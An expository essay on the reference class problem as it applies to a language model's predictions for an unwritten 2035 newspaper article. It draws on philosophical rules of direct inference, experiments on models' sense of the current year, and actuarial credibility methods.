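Steeger borrows an example from the philosopher John Norton. As a ball of radius 1 metre is stretched lengthwise, the ratio of its surface area to its volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36. For a cylinder of the same radius, the ratio approaches 2 as the length grows. Both shapes approach the same infinitely long cylinder, so we can't read a ratio off that cylinder. But 2.36 is still accurate for a long, finite stretched ball, which is all we need it for. Steeger likewise treats a probability as a limit that comes within a chosen tolerance of the frequency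 in a finite class of actual cases.

This seems a good account of the prompts that occur in training data. If "The kettle is" occurs 60 times and "on" follows 48 times, a limit of 0.8 describes those cases, and we don't have to assume that the prompt occurs infinitely many times. But Steeger's defence depends on tying the limit to cases that exist, and there are none for the 2035 opening. We could approximate the frequency in some wider class, such as newspaper articles, but Steeger's definition takes the reference class as given.

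In the third argument, Hájek compares the imaginary tosses to a puzzle about rules that the philosopher Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein's writings. Someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both operations. The sceptic asks what fact about the past makes 125 the right answer and 5 the wrong one. Hájek argues that a finite record of tosses likewise does not determine how the sequence would have continued.

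A training run also leaves a finite record. One objective scores a model's predictions from the opening of a newspaper article against the frequencies in newspaper articles, whatever the article's date. A second objective does the same for articles dated up to 2019, but for later dates it uses the frequencies in future-dated texts. We can define both so that they give identical scores on every text GPT-3 saw in training, in which case its training run was as much a run of the second objective as of the first.

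The prediction objective is worse off than addition, so the parallel has limits. Kripke's sceptic challenges every rule, which alone would give engineers no reason to worry. But nearly everyone who has learned to add will answer 125, and "quus" is a philosopher's contrivance, whereas sensible people could disagree about how to score the 2035 article. A teacher who explains "plus" also intends pupils to apply it to large numbers. OpenAI's staff could have settled the matter with a similar intention, but they probably had none about newspapers from 2035 when they were filtering web pages.

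### Asking for news from the future

Developers who do have such an intention can build it into the training. *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History* (2024) sets up a task, tested on abstracts, in which a model must generate each year's documents from those of earlier years. The model should "assign high probability to future texts based on the temporal history of texts", so the obvious standard for a newspaper article dated 2035 is what newspapers print in 2035. Neither the 60% nor the 10% is then the target, because newspapers may have changed by 2035. Nobody can compute the score yet, but it is clear what would make a prediction good. GPT-3's developers did not train it on this task.

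An ordinary language model has to work out from the prompt what sort of text it has been given. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and four co-authors, compares such a model to a predictor of what a camera will show. The "camera" is the procedure that turns events in the world into training text, from people writing on the internet to the software that collects, filters and tokenizes the pages. Given a prompt, a good predictor in effect infers which states of the world would most likely have produced that text, then predicts what the camera would record next. The paper offers this as a way of thinking about models and does not claim that a model literally performs the inference.

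On this picture, the explanation for an unusual prompt depends on what other information the model has. One of their examples is a prompt indicating that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but if it also has the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there had been an earthquake. Similarly, given a newspaper article from 2035, a model trained on text from before 2020 might infer that someone had most likely made it up.

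"Conditioning Predictive Models" acknowledges that the model has to estimate when a text entered the collection, and that it is unclear whether training on the past alone will produce a model that can predict the future. The paper's safety proposal also requires the model to have a fixed, physical conception of its camera. That would help, but two different cameras would have produced the same training data. One stopped recording when OpenAI finished collecting GPT-3's data, and any article dated 2035 that it recorded was an invention or a mistake. The other is still running and will eventually record real articles from 2035.

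Abram Demski, another AI safety researcher, discusses almost the same prompt in *Taking LLMs Seriously (As Language Models)*. A user who asks ChatGPT for news articles from 2030 can't tell whether the result is a real extrapolation, a set of science fiction clichés, or text that later training has shaped to sound helpful and plausible. Demski would rather label the training texts with their type, date, author and so on, and let the user ask for "media type: news article" and "publication date: 2030". *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests something similar, such as specifying that an article appeared at the *New York Times*'s web address, since anyone can type the newspaper's name.

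Labels should make the model more likely to draw on news rather than fiction. But no training text has a publication date of 2030, and Demski concedes that "we still fundamentally don't know what we're getting". Labels can also introduce an unintended reference class. If most of the texts with an author label are academic papers, naming an author may make the model write like an academic, even if that author never did. Demski treats this as a flaw that better training should remove.

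Demski also mentions the problem illustrated by Venn's consumptive Englishman, that the figures for each of two labels do not determine the figure for things that have both. The 60% and the 10% are compatible with almost any figure for future-dated newspaper articles.

Naive Bayes, a standard shortcut, assumes that the two labels are independent of each other among texts that turn to a disaster, and also among texts that don't. The odds given both labels are then the odds given the first times the odds given the second, divided by the overall odds in the collection. Here that is 1.5 × 1/9, divided by the overall odds.

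| Share of all texts that turn to a disaster | Estimate for future-dated newspaper articles |
|---|---|
| 10% | 60% |
| 30% | 28% |
| 50% | 14% |

Even with this strong assumption, the answer ranges from 14% to 60% depending on the overall share, which in turn depends on the mix of texts in the collection. Doubling the weight of Wikipedia could change the best prediction for a 2035 newspaper article.

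Experiments on how models handle dates suggest that a user can't simply tell a model which class to use. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and found, for each model, the first year at which present and future forms of the next verb became more probable than past ones. Across 13 base models, which have had only predictive training, that year differed from the end of the training data by 0.85 years on average.

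The models were much less consistent when asked for the year more directly. The smallest OLMo 2 base model switched tense at 2023, the year its data ended, but when completing sentences that state the current year, it gave answers that varied widely and averaged 2011. So "the year the model supposes it is" may not refer to a single year, which is a difficulty for a reading of the objective that begins "supposing typical internet text from 2019".

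van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to change the current year by stating a different one in the prompt. This succeeded for 94.6% of 351 target years if success meant that the model named the new year, but for only 1.7% if it meant that the verb tense switched there. A user who writes "It is now 2036" above the article may therefore get a model that agrees about the date and goes on treating 2035 as the future. This is suggestive at most, because the experiment measured tenses and not the subjects of articles. Short phrases like "In 2030 there" are also common enough to count, and the researchers found that OLMo 2's tense probabilities were close to the counts in its training data. For those phrases the loss gives the model a frequency to match, which it does not do for the full opening of an unwritten article.

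### Predicting text and predicting events

Most people who ask for a newspaper from 2035 want to know what will happen in 2035. According to Wagner and Abend, the probabilities of text match the probabilities of events only if the writer has observed the outcome and always reports it faithfully. Nobody who wrote the texts dated 2035 in GPT-3's training data had observed that year's events. The 60% therefore reflects how often people put disasters into an imagined future, and it would stay the same even if the century had no disasters.

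The newspaper figure is better in this respect, because reporters mostly write about things that have happened. But newspapers choose what to cover, so even if a tenth of their articles are about disasters, the chance of a disaster on a given day isn't necessarily one in ten.

A user may also want the model's single best guess, which changes the ideal output even when everyone agrees on the reference class. Suppose the class is future-dated texts, and "a disaster" is the right answer 60% of the time. A model that always gives that answer is right 60% of the time, while a model that gives it at random in 60% of its replies is right only 52% of the time, because 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. To maximize accuracy, a model should therefore put all its probability on the likelier answer. Under log loss, that policy has an infinite expected penalty, because the other answer is sometimes right.

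The wording of the prompt can decide which of these tasks the model faces. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a question that quotes it and asks which word is most likely to come next. A model completing the sentence should give "is" and "are" the probabilities with which people write them, while a model answering the question should always choose the more likely word. Wagner and Abend think earlier researchers were wrong to expect the two sets of probabilities to match and to treat the difference as a failure of the models.

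They also ask how a model should answer "Is Earth flat or round?" when about a tenth of people would say it is flat. A model that reproduced the distribution of people's answers would argue for a flat Earth in about one conversation in ten, possibly with complete confidence. It would be an excellent predictor of what people say, but a user who wants the truth needs something other than a sample of opinions, even though the frequencies are known and nobody disputes the reference class.

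Wagner and Abend think the most suitable way to get the probability of an event from a model is to ask the model to state it. We could ask GPT-3's successors how likely a major disaster is on 3 March 2035, and one would either happen that day or not, whether or not anyone had written an article. Once we define "major disaster", the question no longer depends on which writer we imagine. The model still needs some group of past days from which to estimate the answer, as Venn's clerk needed a mortality table.

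Wagner and Abend's own analysis assumes that a lasting distribution lies behind the training text. They say this is probably an oversimplification, because language keeps changing. The assumption matters a lot for the 2035 article. The 10% is a reasonable guide to what newspapers will print if they keep writing as they did before 2020. If their writing changes, a forecaster has to judge how, and two forecasters trained on the same text to the same loss could judge differently.

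## Philosophers' rules for choosing a reference class

Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing which mortality table the clerk in Venn's office should use for John Smith. They call the task direct inference, which means going from a frequency in a group to a probability for one of its members. If any of these rules worked in general, it would also determine what probability a model should assign to a disaster in the newspaper article dated 2035.

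### The narrowest class with reliable figures

Reichenbach's rule was to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference* (2012), splits this into two principles. The first is that if Smith belongs to a class and we know what share of it reaches 61, we have a reason to give him that probability of reaching 61. The second is that we lose this reason if we know the share is different in a narrower class that lies within the first and also includes him. So if Smith is a consumptive man of fifty, a clerk with different figures for men of fifty and for consumptive men of fifty has to use the figure for consumptives.

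Most philosophers found the preference for narrower reference classes too obvious to need an argument. *On the Preference for More Specific Reference Classes* (Thorn, 2017) defends it on grounds of accuracy. Suppose that 80 of 100 men aged 50 will live to 61. Twenty of the 100 have tuberculosis, and only 5 of those 20 will live to 61, compared with 75 of the other 80. Giving every man a probability of 0.8 results in an average log loss of 0.50, while giving the men with tuberculosis 0.25 and the others 0.94 reduces it to 0.30.

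Thorn proves that this holds in general. No policy that gives the same probability to everyone with the same known description is more accurate than using the frequency for that description. The result covers log loss and every other proper scoring rule, meaning any rule that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. It also holds if the clerk cares more about some men than others, because the narrow figures are at least as accurate within each description.

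The proof assumes that the clerk knows the exact frequencies in the population on which the predictions will be scored. Smith is one of the 20 consumptives, so the figure of 5 in 20 already includes his outcome. A language model is in a similar position on its training data, where the narrowest class for most long prompts contains a single text and the most accurate policy is to recite it. For a new prompt, the only available frequencies come from other texts. Thorn extends the result to expected frequencies, which are averages of the possible frequencies weighted by their probability. But two forecasters with different expectations will then have different best policies.

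Reichenbach's rule also needs a standard for "reliable", which depends on what the estimate is used for. If the clerk has records of 20 consumptives, an estimate of 25% has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough to show that consumptives die younger than other men, but much too rough for setting a premium to the nearest percent.

### Classes that no relevant property divides

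Without the condition about reliability, the rule would lead to the class whose only member is John Smith. The frequency in that class is either 0 or 1, and the clerk doesn't know which. The American philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest homogeneous class instead. A class is homogeneous if no relevant property divides it into parts with different frequencies. If smoking affects how long consumptives live, the clerk has to separate the smokers, but if hair colour makes no difference, the clerk should ignore it and keep the larger number of records.

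Salmon's rule is closer to Reichenbach's than it looks. Thorn points out that a different frequency in a narrower class shows that the wider class was not homogeneous, so either rule gives the clerk a reason to use the narrower one. Salmon adds a reason to stop narrowing the class that doesn't depend on how many records there are.

However, the clerk can't establish that a class is homogeneous. The property "will reach 61" perfectly divides any class in which some men live and others die. Salmon therefore had to exclude properties that depend on the outcome, but many others remain. Twenty men can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, and if five of the men survive, about nine in ten of these divisions give the two groups different survival rates. A few of the differences may reflect real causes of death, but most are luck. Roth and Tolbert note in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem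 at Scale* (2025) that nobody can use finite data to verify a requirement about every possible division. Salmon's formulation also treats a reference class as an infinite sequence of events in time, and Thorn sees no obvious way to adapt it to an ordinary population such as men of fifty.

### Narrow classes with little information

The American philosopher Henry Kyburg dealt with the class containing only Smith by expressing frequencies as ranges. The clerk knows only that this class's frequency lies between 0 and 1. Under Kyburg's rule, a narrower class overrides a wider one only if their ranges conflict, and a range that contains the other does not conflict with it. Bacchus, Halpern and colleagues illustrate this in *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief* (1996) with a magpie called Tweety. Suppose we know that 70% to 80% of birds chirp, but only that between 0% and 99%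 of magpies do. Always using the narrowest class gives Tweety a probability of chirping between 0 and 0.99, while Kyburg's rule gives the more useful range of 0.7 to 0.8.

Thorn found a case in which Kyburg's rule leaves out relevant information. Suppose that 51% of all the balls in a company's urns are red, and that one particular ball comes from an urn of 100. With no other information, 0.51 is a reasonable probability that this ball is red. Now someone counts 49 white balls in that urn, so the proportion of red balls in it is between 0 and 0.51. Because this range includes 0.51, Kyburg's rule leaves the probability unchanged. But the probability should fall, because the urn can't have a larger share of red balls than the average and may well have a smaller one.

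Thorn's remedy is to ignore a narrower class only if we know no more about it than about an arbitrary group of the same size from the wider class. This test gives the right answer for the urn and the class containing only Smith. It depends on what a person knows, so two people with different information can correctly use different classes for the same ball. Wallmann also argues, in *A Bayesian Solution to the Conflict of Narrowness and Precision* (2017), that the rule as Kyburg later developed it gives unreasonable probabilities.

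A narrow class can also have very precise figures and still be useless. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, Eric has jaundice, and 80% of patients with jaundice have hepatitis. But Eric also belongs to a narrower class, made up of himself and every jaundiced patient without hepatitis, in which the frequency of hepatitis is close to zero. Kyburg and the philosopher John Pollock excluded most such classes by restricting classes formed by joining groups with "or". But this restriction can also exclude good evidence. Bacchus and colleagues mention that a doctor might have a single figure for Tay-Sachs disease among babies from either of two populations, one Jewish and one French-Canadian.

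Kyburg and Pollock said that a proper reference class must correspond to a "projectable" property, one that supports conclusions about new cases. Thorn objects that they gave no criteria for recognising such a property and used the idea to dismiss counterexamples. The 2035 article raises the same difficulty, because the class "newspaper articles up to 2019 and invented articles after that" sounds contrived but may accurately describe what a collection gathered in 2019 contains.

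### When two classes overlap

Preferring the narrower class doesn't help us choose between Englishmen and consumptives, because neither class lies inside the other. Reichenbach thought that no formal rule could help here, and that one should gather figures on consumptive Englishmen in Madeira before drawing a conclusion. This is sound advice for a statistician, but a sick man may have to decide before those figures are available. Bacchus and colleagues make a similar complaint about rules that yield no useful answer when the figures conflict. In their example, 15% of people with high cholesterol and 9% of heavy smokers develop heart disease. For a man in both groups, Kyburg's system gave only the range from 0 to 1 for his probability of heart disease.

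Kyburg and Choh Man Teng proposed in 2001 that the probability lies between the two known frequencies. In Venn's example, nine in ten Englishmen suffer harm in Madeira and nine in ten consumptives benefit, so their rule puts a consumptive Englishman's risk of harm between 10% and 90%. In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (2019), Thorn derives a single number instead.

Imagine a hundred Englishmen and a hundred consumptives who have been to Madeira, and pair every Englishman with every consumptive. Of these 10,000 pairs, keep only those in which both people had the same outcome. Both suffered harm in 90 × 10 = 900 pairs, and both benefited in 10 × 90 = 900, so the share of harm is one half. The consumptive Englishman, paired with himself, belongs to this class of pairs. By Thorn's definition the class is narrower than either of the original two, so Reichenbach's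 preference for narrow classes now gives an answer. If the two known frequencies are *a* and *b*, the new one is

*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

*Computing Reference Classes* (Loui, 1986) describes a program that applies Kyburg's rules, with baseball games as the example. Loui uses the same formula for conflicting classes and compares it to an independence assumption. Pollock's formula also includes how common the outcome is overall, and it matches naive Bayes exactly. Thorn's formula matches naive Bayes when the outcome occurs in half of all cases.

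| Frequencies in the two classes | Kyburg and Teng | Thorn | Pollock, if the outcome occurs in 10% of all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% (harm in Madeira) | 10% to 90% | 50% | 90% |
| 60% and 10% (disaster in the 2035 article) | 10% to 60% | 14% | 60% |
| 60% and 70% | 60% to 70% | 78% | 97% |

Thorn's estimate in the bottom row is higher than both known frequencies. Thorn defends this by arguing that two separate signs of the same outcome should make it more likely than either does alone. That is reasonable if the signs are separate, but we can't tell from the two frequencies whether they are.

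Thorn criticises Pollock's theory for depending on a property's overall frequency, meaning its frequency among all objects. If only 1% of all objects have a property, but half the members of each of two classes have it, Pollock's formula estimates that 99% of the objects in both classes have it. This is a fair objection to counting all objects. But a sensible overall frequency, such as the share of texts in a collection that turn to a disaster, is evidence, and Thorn grants that it can matter.

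Another problem is that the answer changes if we use groups of three instead of pairs. Suppose each group has one Englishman and two consumptives, and we again keep only the groups in which everyone had the same outcome. Everyone suffered harm in 90 × 10 × 10 = 9,000 groups and everyone benefited in 10 × 90 × 90 = 81,000, so the risk of harm falls to 10%. Thorn replies that a still narrower class, in which both consumptives are the same person, restores the answer of one half. But a critic could then move to groups of four, and so on indefinitely. Thorn stops the regress by limiting the size of the groups, but admits to having no "direct and compelling argument" for a limit. Thorn's indirect argument is that without a limit, the same trick would defeat every direct inference.

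Bacchus and colleagues calculate probabilities without using reference classes. Their "random-worlds" method lists every possible arrangement of properties among a fixed number of individuals and keeps the arrangements that fit what we know. The probability of a statement is the value that the share of these arrangements in which it is true approaches as the number of individuals grows. The method gives the same answers as Reichenbach's in simple cases and combines conflicting figures in harder ones.

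But the list of arrangements depends on the vocabulary. If the only colour words are "white" and "not white", and we know nothing else, a given ball is white in half the arrangements. If the words are "white", "red" and "blue", it is white in only a third. Someone who uses this method therefore has to choose a vocabulary instead of a reference class.

### The same problem in other theories of probability

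The reference class problem affects frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies, but Hájek argued in 2007 that it also affects most rival theories. If he is right, rejecting frequentism isn't enough to avoid the problem.

On the classical theory, associated with Pierre-Simon Laplace, the probability of an outcome is its share of the equally possible cases. Suppose we know only that a machine cuts square tiles with sides of up to a metre. The chance that a tile's side is under half a metre is one half if all lengths are equally possible, but a quarter if all areas are. The same tile therefore gets a different probability depending on whether we classify it by length or by area.

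The logical theory treats probability as the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis. For Rudolf Carnap, its best-known defender, that degree depends on the language used to state the evidence and on a number called lambda that someone has to choose. It also depends on which evidence we include, because "Smith is an Englishman" and "Smith is a consumptive" support different conclusions. Carnap's rule was to include everything we know. But as Thorn points out, this does not by itself make the probability equal to the frequency in the narrowest class, because it leaves open how strongly the total evidence supports the conclusion.

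Propensity theorists define a probability as the physical tendency of a set-up to produce an outcome. If tendencies belong to repeatable kinds of set-up, we have to decide which kind Smith's next eleven years belong to. Some propensity theorists avoid this choice by attaching the tendency to the complete state of the world at one moment. But that state never recurs, so we can't learn the tendency from a mortality table.

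Subjectivists take probabilities to be degrees of belief. If a person's beliefs only have to be consistent with one another, there is no need to choose a reference class, but then one clerk can give Smith a 1% chance of reaching 61 and another a 99% chance, and neither has made a mistake. Many subjectivists add that beliefs should match known frequencies, but they then have to choose which class's frequencies to use.

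Hájek calls the accounts of probability that escape the reference class problem "no-theory" theories, because they leave it unclear why anyone should rely on probabilities when deciding what to do. I see no easy way around this difficulty for language models.

Even if we call a model's outputs degrees of belief, we still need a standard to judge whether they are good predictions. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point against a proposal to read probabilities about individuals as degrees of belief instead of propensities. It argues that the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain the beliefs.

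Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, tries to solve the reference class problem with physics. Physics specifies a single space of possibilities, in which each point gives the position and momentum of every particle, and Hubert defines probabilities as the long-run frequencies that almost all starting points produce. This may work for gases and coins, but Hubert accepts that it does not recover everything people say about probability. In practice, no one could use the positions of particles to derive the share of disaster stories in a newspaper.

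### Conditional probability without a ratio

The metaphysical version of the reference class problem is the question of Smith's one true probability of reaching 61. Hájek answers that "the probability that Smith reaches 61" is incomplete, much as "Smith is taller than" is. Smith has one probability of reaching 61 given that he is an Englishman and another given that he is a consumptive, and these do not contradict each other.

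This works only if conditional probability is the basic notion. Textbooks usually define the probability of *A* given *B* as the probability of *A* and *B* divided by the probability of *B*. That definition starts from unconditional probabilities, which are the ones in doubt. It also fails when *B* has probability zero. Suppose someone picks a point at random on the surface of a perfect globe. Given that the point lies on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely one half. But the equator is a line with no area, so the definition gives zero divided by zero.

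Treating conditional probability as basic lets us legitimately speak of a probability after a prompt that has zero weight, but it doesn't determine its value. Suppose a point is equally likely to be anywhere on the globe. We learn that it lies on the circle through Greenwich and both poles, and we want the probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator. If we treat the circle as the limit of thinner and thinner wedges, like the segments of an orange, the answer is one half, because each wedge is widest at the equator. If we treat it as the limit of thinner and thinner bands of constant width, the answer is one third. The answers differ only because we assigned the circle to different larger regions. Hájek concedes that the epistemic version of the reference class problem, about which class to use, remains.

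Höltgen, who denies that there is a real problem, also doubts that conditional probability is basic. On this view, every probability comes from a prediction method, which describes a case and turns the description into a number. The descriptions don't need probabilities, so it doesn't matter if one has never occurred before. A weather model may never receive the same set of measurements twice and can still forecast rain well. The ratio formula for conditional probability then follows from requiring the forecasts to match the number of rainy days. If 40 days in a hundred are windy and 30 are both windy and wet, forecasts of rain for the windy days add up to the right total only if they average 30/40, or 0.75.

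Höltgen discusses a probability given to one person, Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from women with the same genetic mutation, and other doctors could have used other categories. Höltgen thinks Jolie was right to treat the figure as her own risk, as long as we remember that it depends on the doctors' method. To choose between methods, we ask which one will be calibrated on the cases that matter, meaning that its probabilities add up to the number of events that happen.

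A good record is some evidence of this. Höltgen considers a method whose probabilities are wrong by 0.2 on average over a whole population. At most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 cases would make the error look smaller than 0.05, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would. But this argument requires an unbiased sample from the population, and people disagree about what the population is for a new kind of prompt. Höltgen also accepts that calibration is "too big of an assumption" for a handful of grave decisions, such as choosing a cancer treatment.

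Hájek and Höltgen agree more than they seem to. Both hold that Smith has no single true probability and leave someone to choose a class or a method. Höltgen would let a purpose guide the choice, but millions of people use the same language model for different purposes, such as writing a plausible newspaper article or a good story.

### Several losses for one prompt

These philosophers were writing about patients, urns and insurance, so applying their results to a language model's loss goes beyond the cases they discussed. Within any one class of texts, the expected loss is well defined and is lowest when the model's probability for a disaster equals the frequency of disasters in that class. For each class, there is therefore a best prediction for the 2035 article, and every model can be ranked by how much its expected loss exceeds the minimum.

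The rankings conflict, and none of the rules gives one class priority over the others in every case. A model that follows Thorn's formula and predicts a disaster with probability 0.14 has an expected loss of 0.33 among newspaper articles, close to the minimum of 0.325. Among future-dated texts, its expected loss is 1.23, and the minimum is 0.673. Saying that the model predicts badly is therefore incomplete unless we name the reference class, just as Hájek thinks a statement of Smith's probability is incomplete without a condition.

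Some comparisons between models come out the same whichever class we use. If every class we consider has a frequency between 10% and 60%, a model that gives a disaster a probability of 0.01 does worse than one that gives it 0.1, and a model that gives it 0.9 does worse than one that gives it 0.6. In general, any prediction outside Kyburg and Teng's range does worse than the nearest end of the range in every class we consider. Between 0.1 and 0.6, which prediction does better depends on the class. A class we left out could also have a frequency outside the range. The newspapers of 2035 could print disasters more than 60% of the time, just as nearly all of Venn's consumptive Englishmen could have died in Madeira.

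## How actuaries price a case with little data

An insurer has to quote John Smith a premium even if nobody can say which reference class is his. Its actuaries, who calculate the premiums, can do this without claiming to have found the right class because the insurer sells many policies. Suppose it insures 1,000 people for £10,000 each and a tenth of them claim. It pays out £1 million whether every customer had a 10% chance of claiming, or 100 were certain to claim and the other 900 were certain not to. Höltgen points out that calibration doesn't tell us which events will happen, but someone who cares equally about each event, like an insurer with a thousand identical policies, doesn't need to know.

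Pooling doesn't help much when there are few records to pool. In *Experience Rating and Credibility*, the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann describes two such cases. An insurer may have no data, or only dubious data, on a customer's class, or the only class of similar customers may be so small that its record means little. Insurers had long dealt with both cases by setting a rate and then adjusting it as claims came in, for example through a no-claims bonus. Bühlmann wanted to know what could justify this practice.

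### A weighted average of two rates

The usual method is to combine the narrow group's own rate with the rate of a broader group:

estimate = *Z* × narrow rate + (1 − *Z*) × broad rate.

*Z* is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1. In Bühlmann's version it is *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *n* is the number of cases in the narrow group's record and *K* is a constant that sets how quickly the insurer comes to trust that record.

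We can apply this to the newspaper article dated 2035. Suppose we search the training data and find ten newspaper articles with future dates, such as spoof front pages and misprints, and six of them go on to describe a disaster. The narrow rate is 0.6, and the broad rate for all newspaper articles is still 0.1. If *K* is 40, *Z* is 10/(10 + 40), or 0.2, and the estimate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.20. If *K* is 10, *Z* is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.35.

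| Future-dated newspaper articles on record, 60% with a disaster | Estimate if *K* = 40 | Estimate if *K* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

The choice of *K* hardly matters with a thousand articles, and it doesn't matter with none because the estimate is then the broad rate.

Bühlmann derived the formula by finding the weight that makes the average squared error as small as possible. The narrow rate is inaccurate because a small sample is partly luck. Its average squared error is the variance within groups divided by *n*. The broad rate is inaccurate because groups really do differ, and its average squared error is the variance between the groups' true rates. A blend with weight *Z* therefore has an average squared error of

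*Z*² × (variance within groups)/*n* + (1 − *Z*)² × (variance between groups).

This is smallest when *Z* = *n*/(*n* + *K*), where *K* is the average variance within groups divided by the variance between group means. If the overall rate is 10%, a *K* of 40 means that groups' true rates typically lie about 5 percentage points from the average. With ten cases per group, the narrow rate alone would typically be wrong by about 9 points, the broad rate by about 5, and the blend by about 4.

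The derivation works for distributions of any shape, but it assumes that each group's rate stays constant over time. Bühlmann urged other actuaries to study groups whose rates follow a trend.

### Estimating K from a portfolio

Bühlmann's formula needs two variances, and he noted that nobody had yet tried to estimate them directly from data. Actuaries now often estimate them from a portfolio, a collection of groups or customers with known records. Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* includes a portfolio of two customers, one with 0, 1 and 0 claims in three successive years and the other with 2, 1 and 2.

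Each customer's claims have a variance of 1/3 from year to year. The two averages, 1/3 and 5/3, have a variance of 8/9. Some of that is luck, so the actuary subtracts 1/9, which is 1/3 divided by the three years, and gets 7/9. *K* is 1/3 divided by 7/9, or 3/7, so *Z* is 7/8. The first customer's estimate moves from 0.33 claims a year to 0.42, and the second's from 1.67 to 1.58.

The method can also fail. In another of the textbook's examples, one customer had 3, 0 and 0 claims and the other had 3, 0 and 3. The subtraction gives a variance between customers of −0.5, which is impossible. Random variation from year to year has hidden any difference between the two customers, so the actuary has to get *K* some other way. According to the textbook, actuaries sometimes choose *K* by judgement, balancing a quick response to new claims against stable premiums.

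Even when the calculation works, its result depends on the portfolio. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose we sort the same newspaper articles into four equal groups in two different ways.

| How we sort the articles | Share with a disaster in each group | *K* | Estimate for the 2035 article |
|---|---|---|---|
| By newspaper | 18%, 8%, 8%, 6% | 40 | 0.20 |
| By section of the paper | 25%, 7%, 7%, 1% | 10 | 0.35 |

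The articles are the same and the overall rate is 10% in both rows. Sections differ from one another more than newspapers do, so sorting by section leads us to trust the ten future-dated articles more. To choose between the rows, we have to decide whether the label "future-dated" separates articles the way newspapers do or the way sections do. We could average the two values of *K*, but we would need weights. We could estimate those weights from a larger collection of ways to sort articles, but someone would have to choose that collection too.

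The formula also treats the narrow group as a random draw from the portfolio. No group in the table has a rate near 60%, so six disasters in ten articles may be a sign that future-dated articles don't belong in the portfolio. In that case, there is little reason to use either 0.20 or 0.35.

### The complement of credibility

Actuaries call the remaining weight, 1 − *Z*, the complement of credibility, and often use the same phrase for the rate that receives it. When data are scarce, this rate makes up most of the premium. *The Complement of Credibility* (Boor, 1996) gives six criteria for choosing it. The rate should predict next year's costs accurately and without bias, meaning it is not systematically too high or too low. Its errors should be independent of the errors in the narrow group's record. For practical reasons, the data should also be available, the calculation should be easy, and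 the actuary should be able to explain how the rate relates to the customers who will pay it.

The independence criterion is the least obvious. Suppose the narrow rate is typically wrong by 3 points and the broad rate by 4. If the errors are unrelated, the best blend is wrong by only 2.4 points, because the errors often partly cancel. If they have a correlation of 0.5, the blend is wrong by about 2.9 points, hardly better than the narrow rate alone. Boor's formula for the error treats the two rates symmetrically, so a more accurate broad rate improves the estimate just as a more accurate narrow rate does.

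Boor works through a case in which a small class of customers cost $50 per unit of cover last year. The actuary could blend this with the class's three-year average of $64, but that average includes last year and so repeats some of the same luck. The whole company's average for last year, $68, is steady because it covers many customers, but it seems to be about $15 too high for this class. The class's own rate group averaged $55, and Boor thinks this is "probably the best choice". He still says the actuary should expect the class to differ from its group, so the group's average has a bias of unknown size.

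Sometimes no existing group fits, and the actuary has to construct one. Boor imagines an insurer that covers few picture-framing shops but many art shops. Framing shops are much like art shops except for the wood and sawdust, so the actuary might take the art shops' fire rate and add a tenth of the difference between it and the rate for lumberyards. If art shops pay $100 and lumberyards $400, a framing shop pays $130. The tenth is openly a guess, but after a few years of fires the actuary could tell whether it was badly wrong.

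The choice of complement can matter more than the choice of *K*. For the 2035 article, the complement so far has been the 10% rate among newspaper articles. The ten future-dated newspaper articles also belong to the wider class of future-dated texts, where the rate is 60%. With that complement, the estimate is 0.60 for any *K*, because the rate among the ten articles is also 60%. Both complements meet Boor's practical criteria, but we can't compare their accuracy without knowing what follows the opening of such an article.

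Feldblum, in *The Complement of Credibility*, a reply published under the same title, points out that actuaries can't always set the weight *Z* first and look for a complement afterwards. In an older method, the weight depends only on the number of claims. A car insurer might fully trust a record of 1,024 claims and give a smaller record a weight equal to the square root of its share of that number, so that 164 claims get 40%. The other 60% goes to the complement, regardless of its quality. Under Bühlmann's approach, a poor record can deserve a high weight if the alternatives are worse. Feldblum attributes the difference to purpose, since the older method is meant to keep premiums stable and Bühlmann's is meant to make them accurate. An actuary therefore needs to know which of these the insurer wants before judging what makes a good complement.

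### Professional standards and a legal limit

In the United States, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Credibility Procedures* (2013), Standard of Practice No. 25, tells actuaries what to consider when they make these choices. It calls the broader group's data "relevant experience" and defines it as data that are predictive "in the actuary's judgment". The data should resemble the narrow group's in features such as demographics and the frequency and size of claims. An actuary should not use data that lack this resemblance and cannot be adjusted to have it. If no suitable data exist, the actuary should use professional judgement to make an estimate, taking into account any data on the narrow group. The standard also tells actuaries to balance the homogeneity of the data against the size of the data set, which is the central conflict in Reichenbach's rule, but it gives no formula for doing so.

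Under Standard No. 12, the Actuarial Standards Board's *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)* (2005), "different sets of risk classes may be appropriate for different purposes". An insurer might use one set to price its policies and another to decide how much money to hold for future claims. The characteristics that define a class must be related to expected costs, but the actuary does not have to show that they cause those costs. They should also be objective, such as "vision corrected to no better than 20/100", which an optician can check, rather than "blindness", which is too vague.

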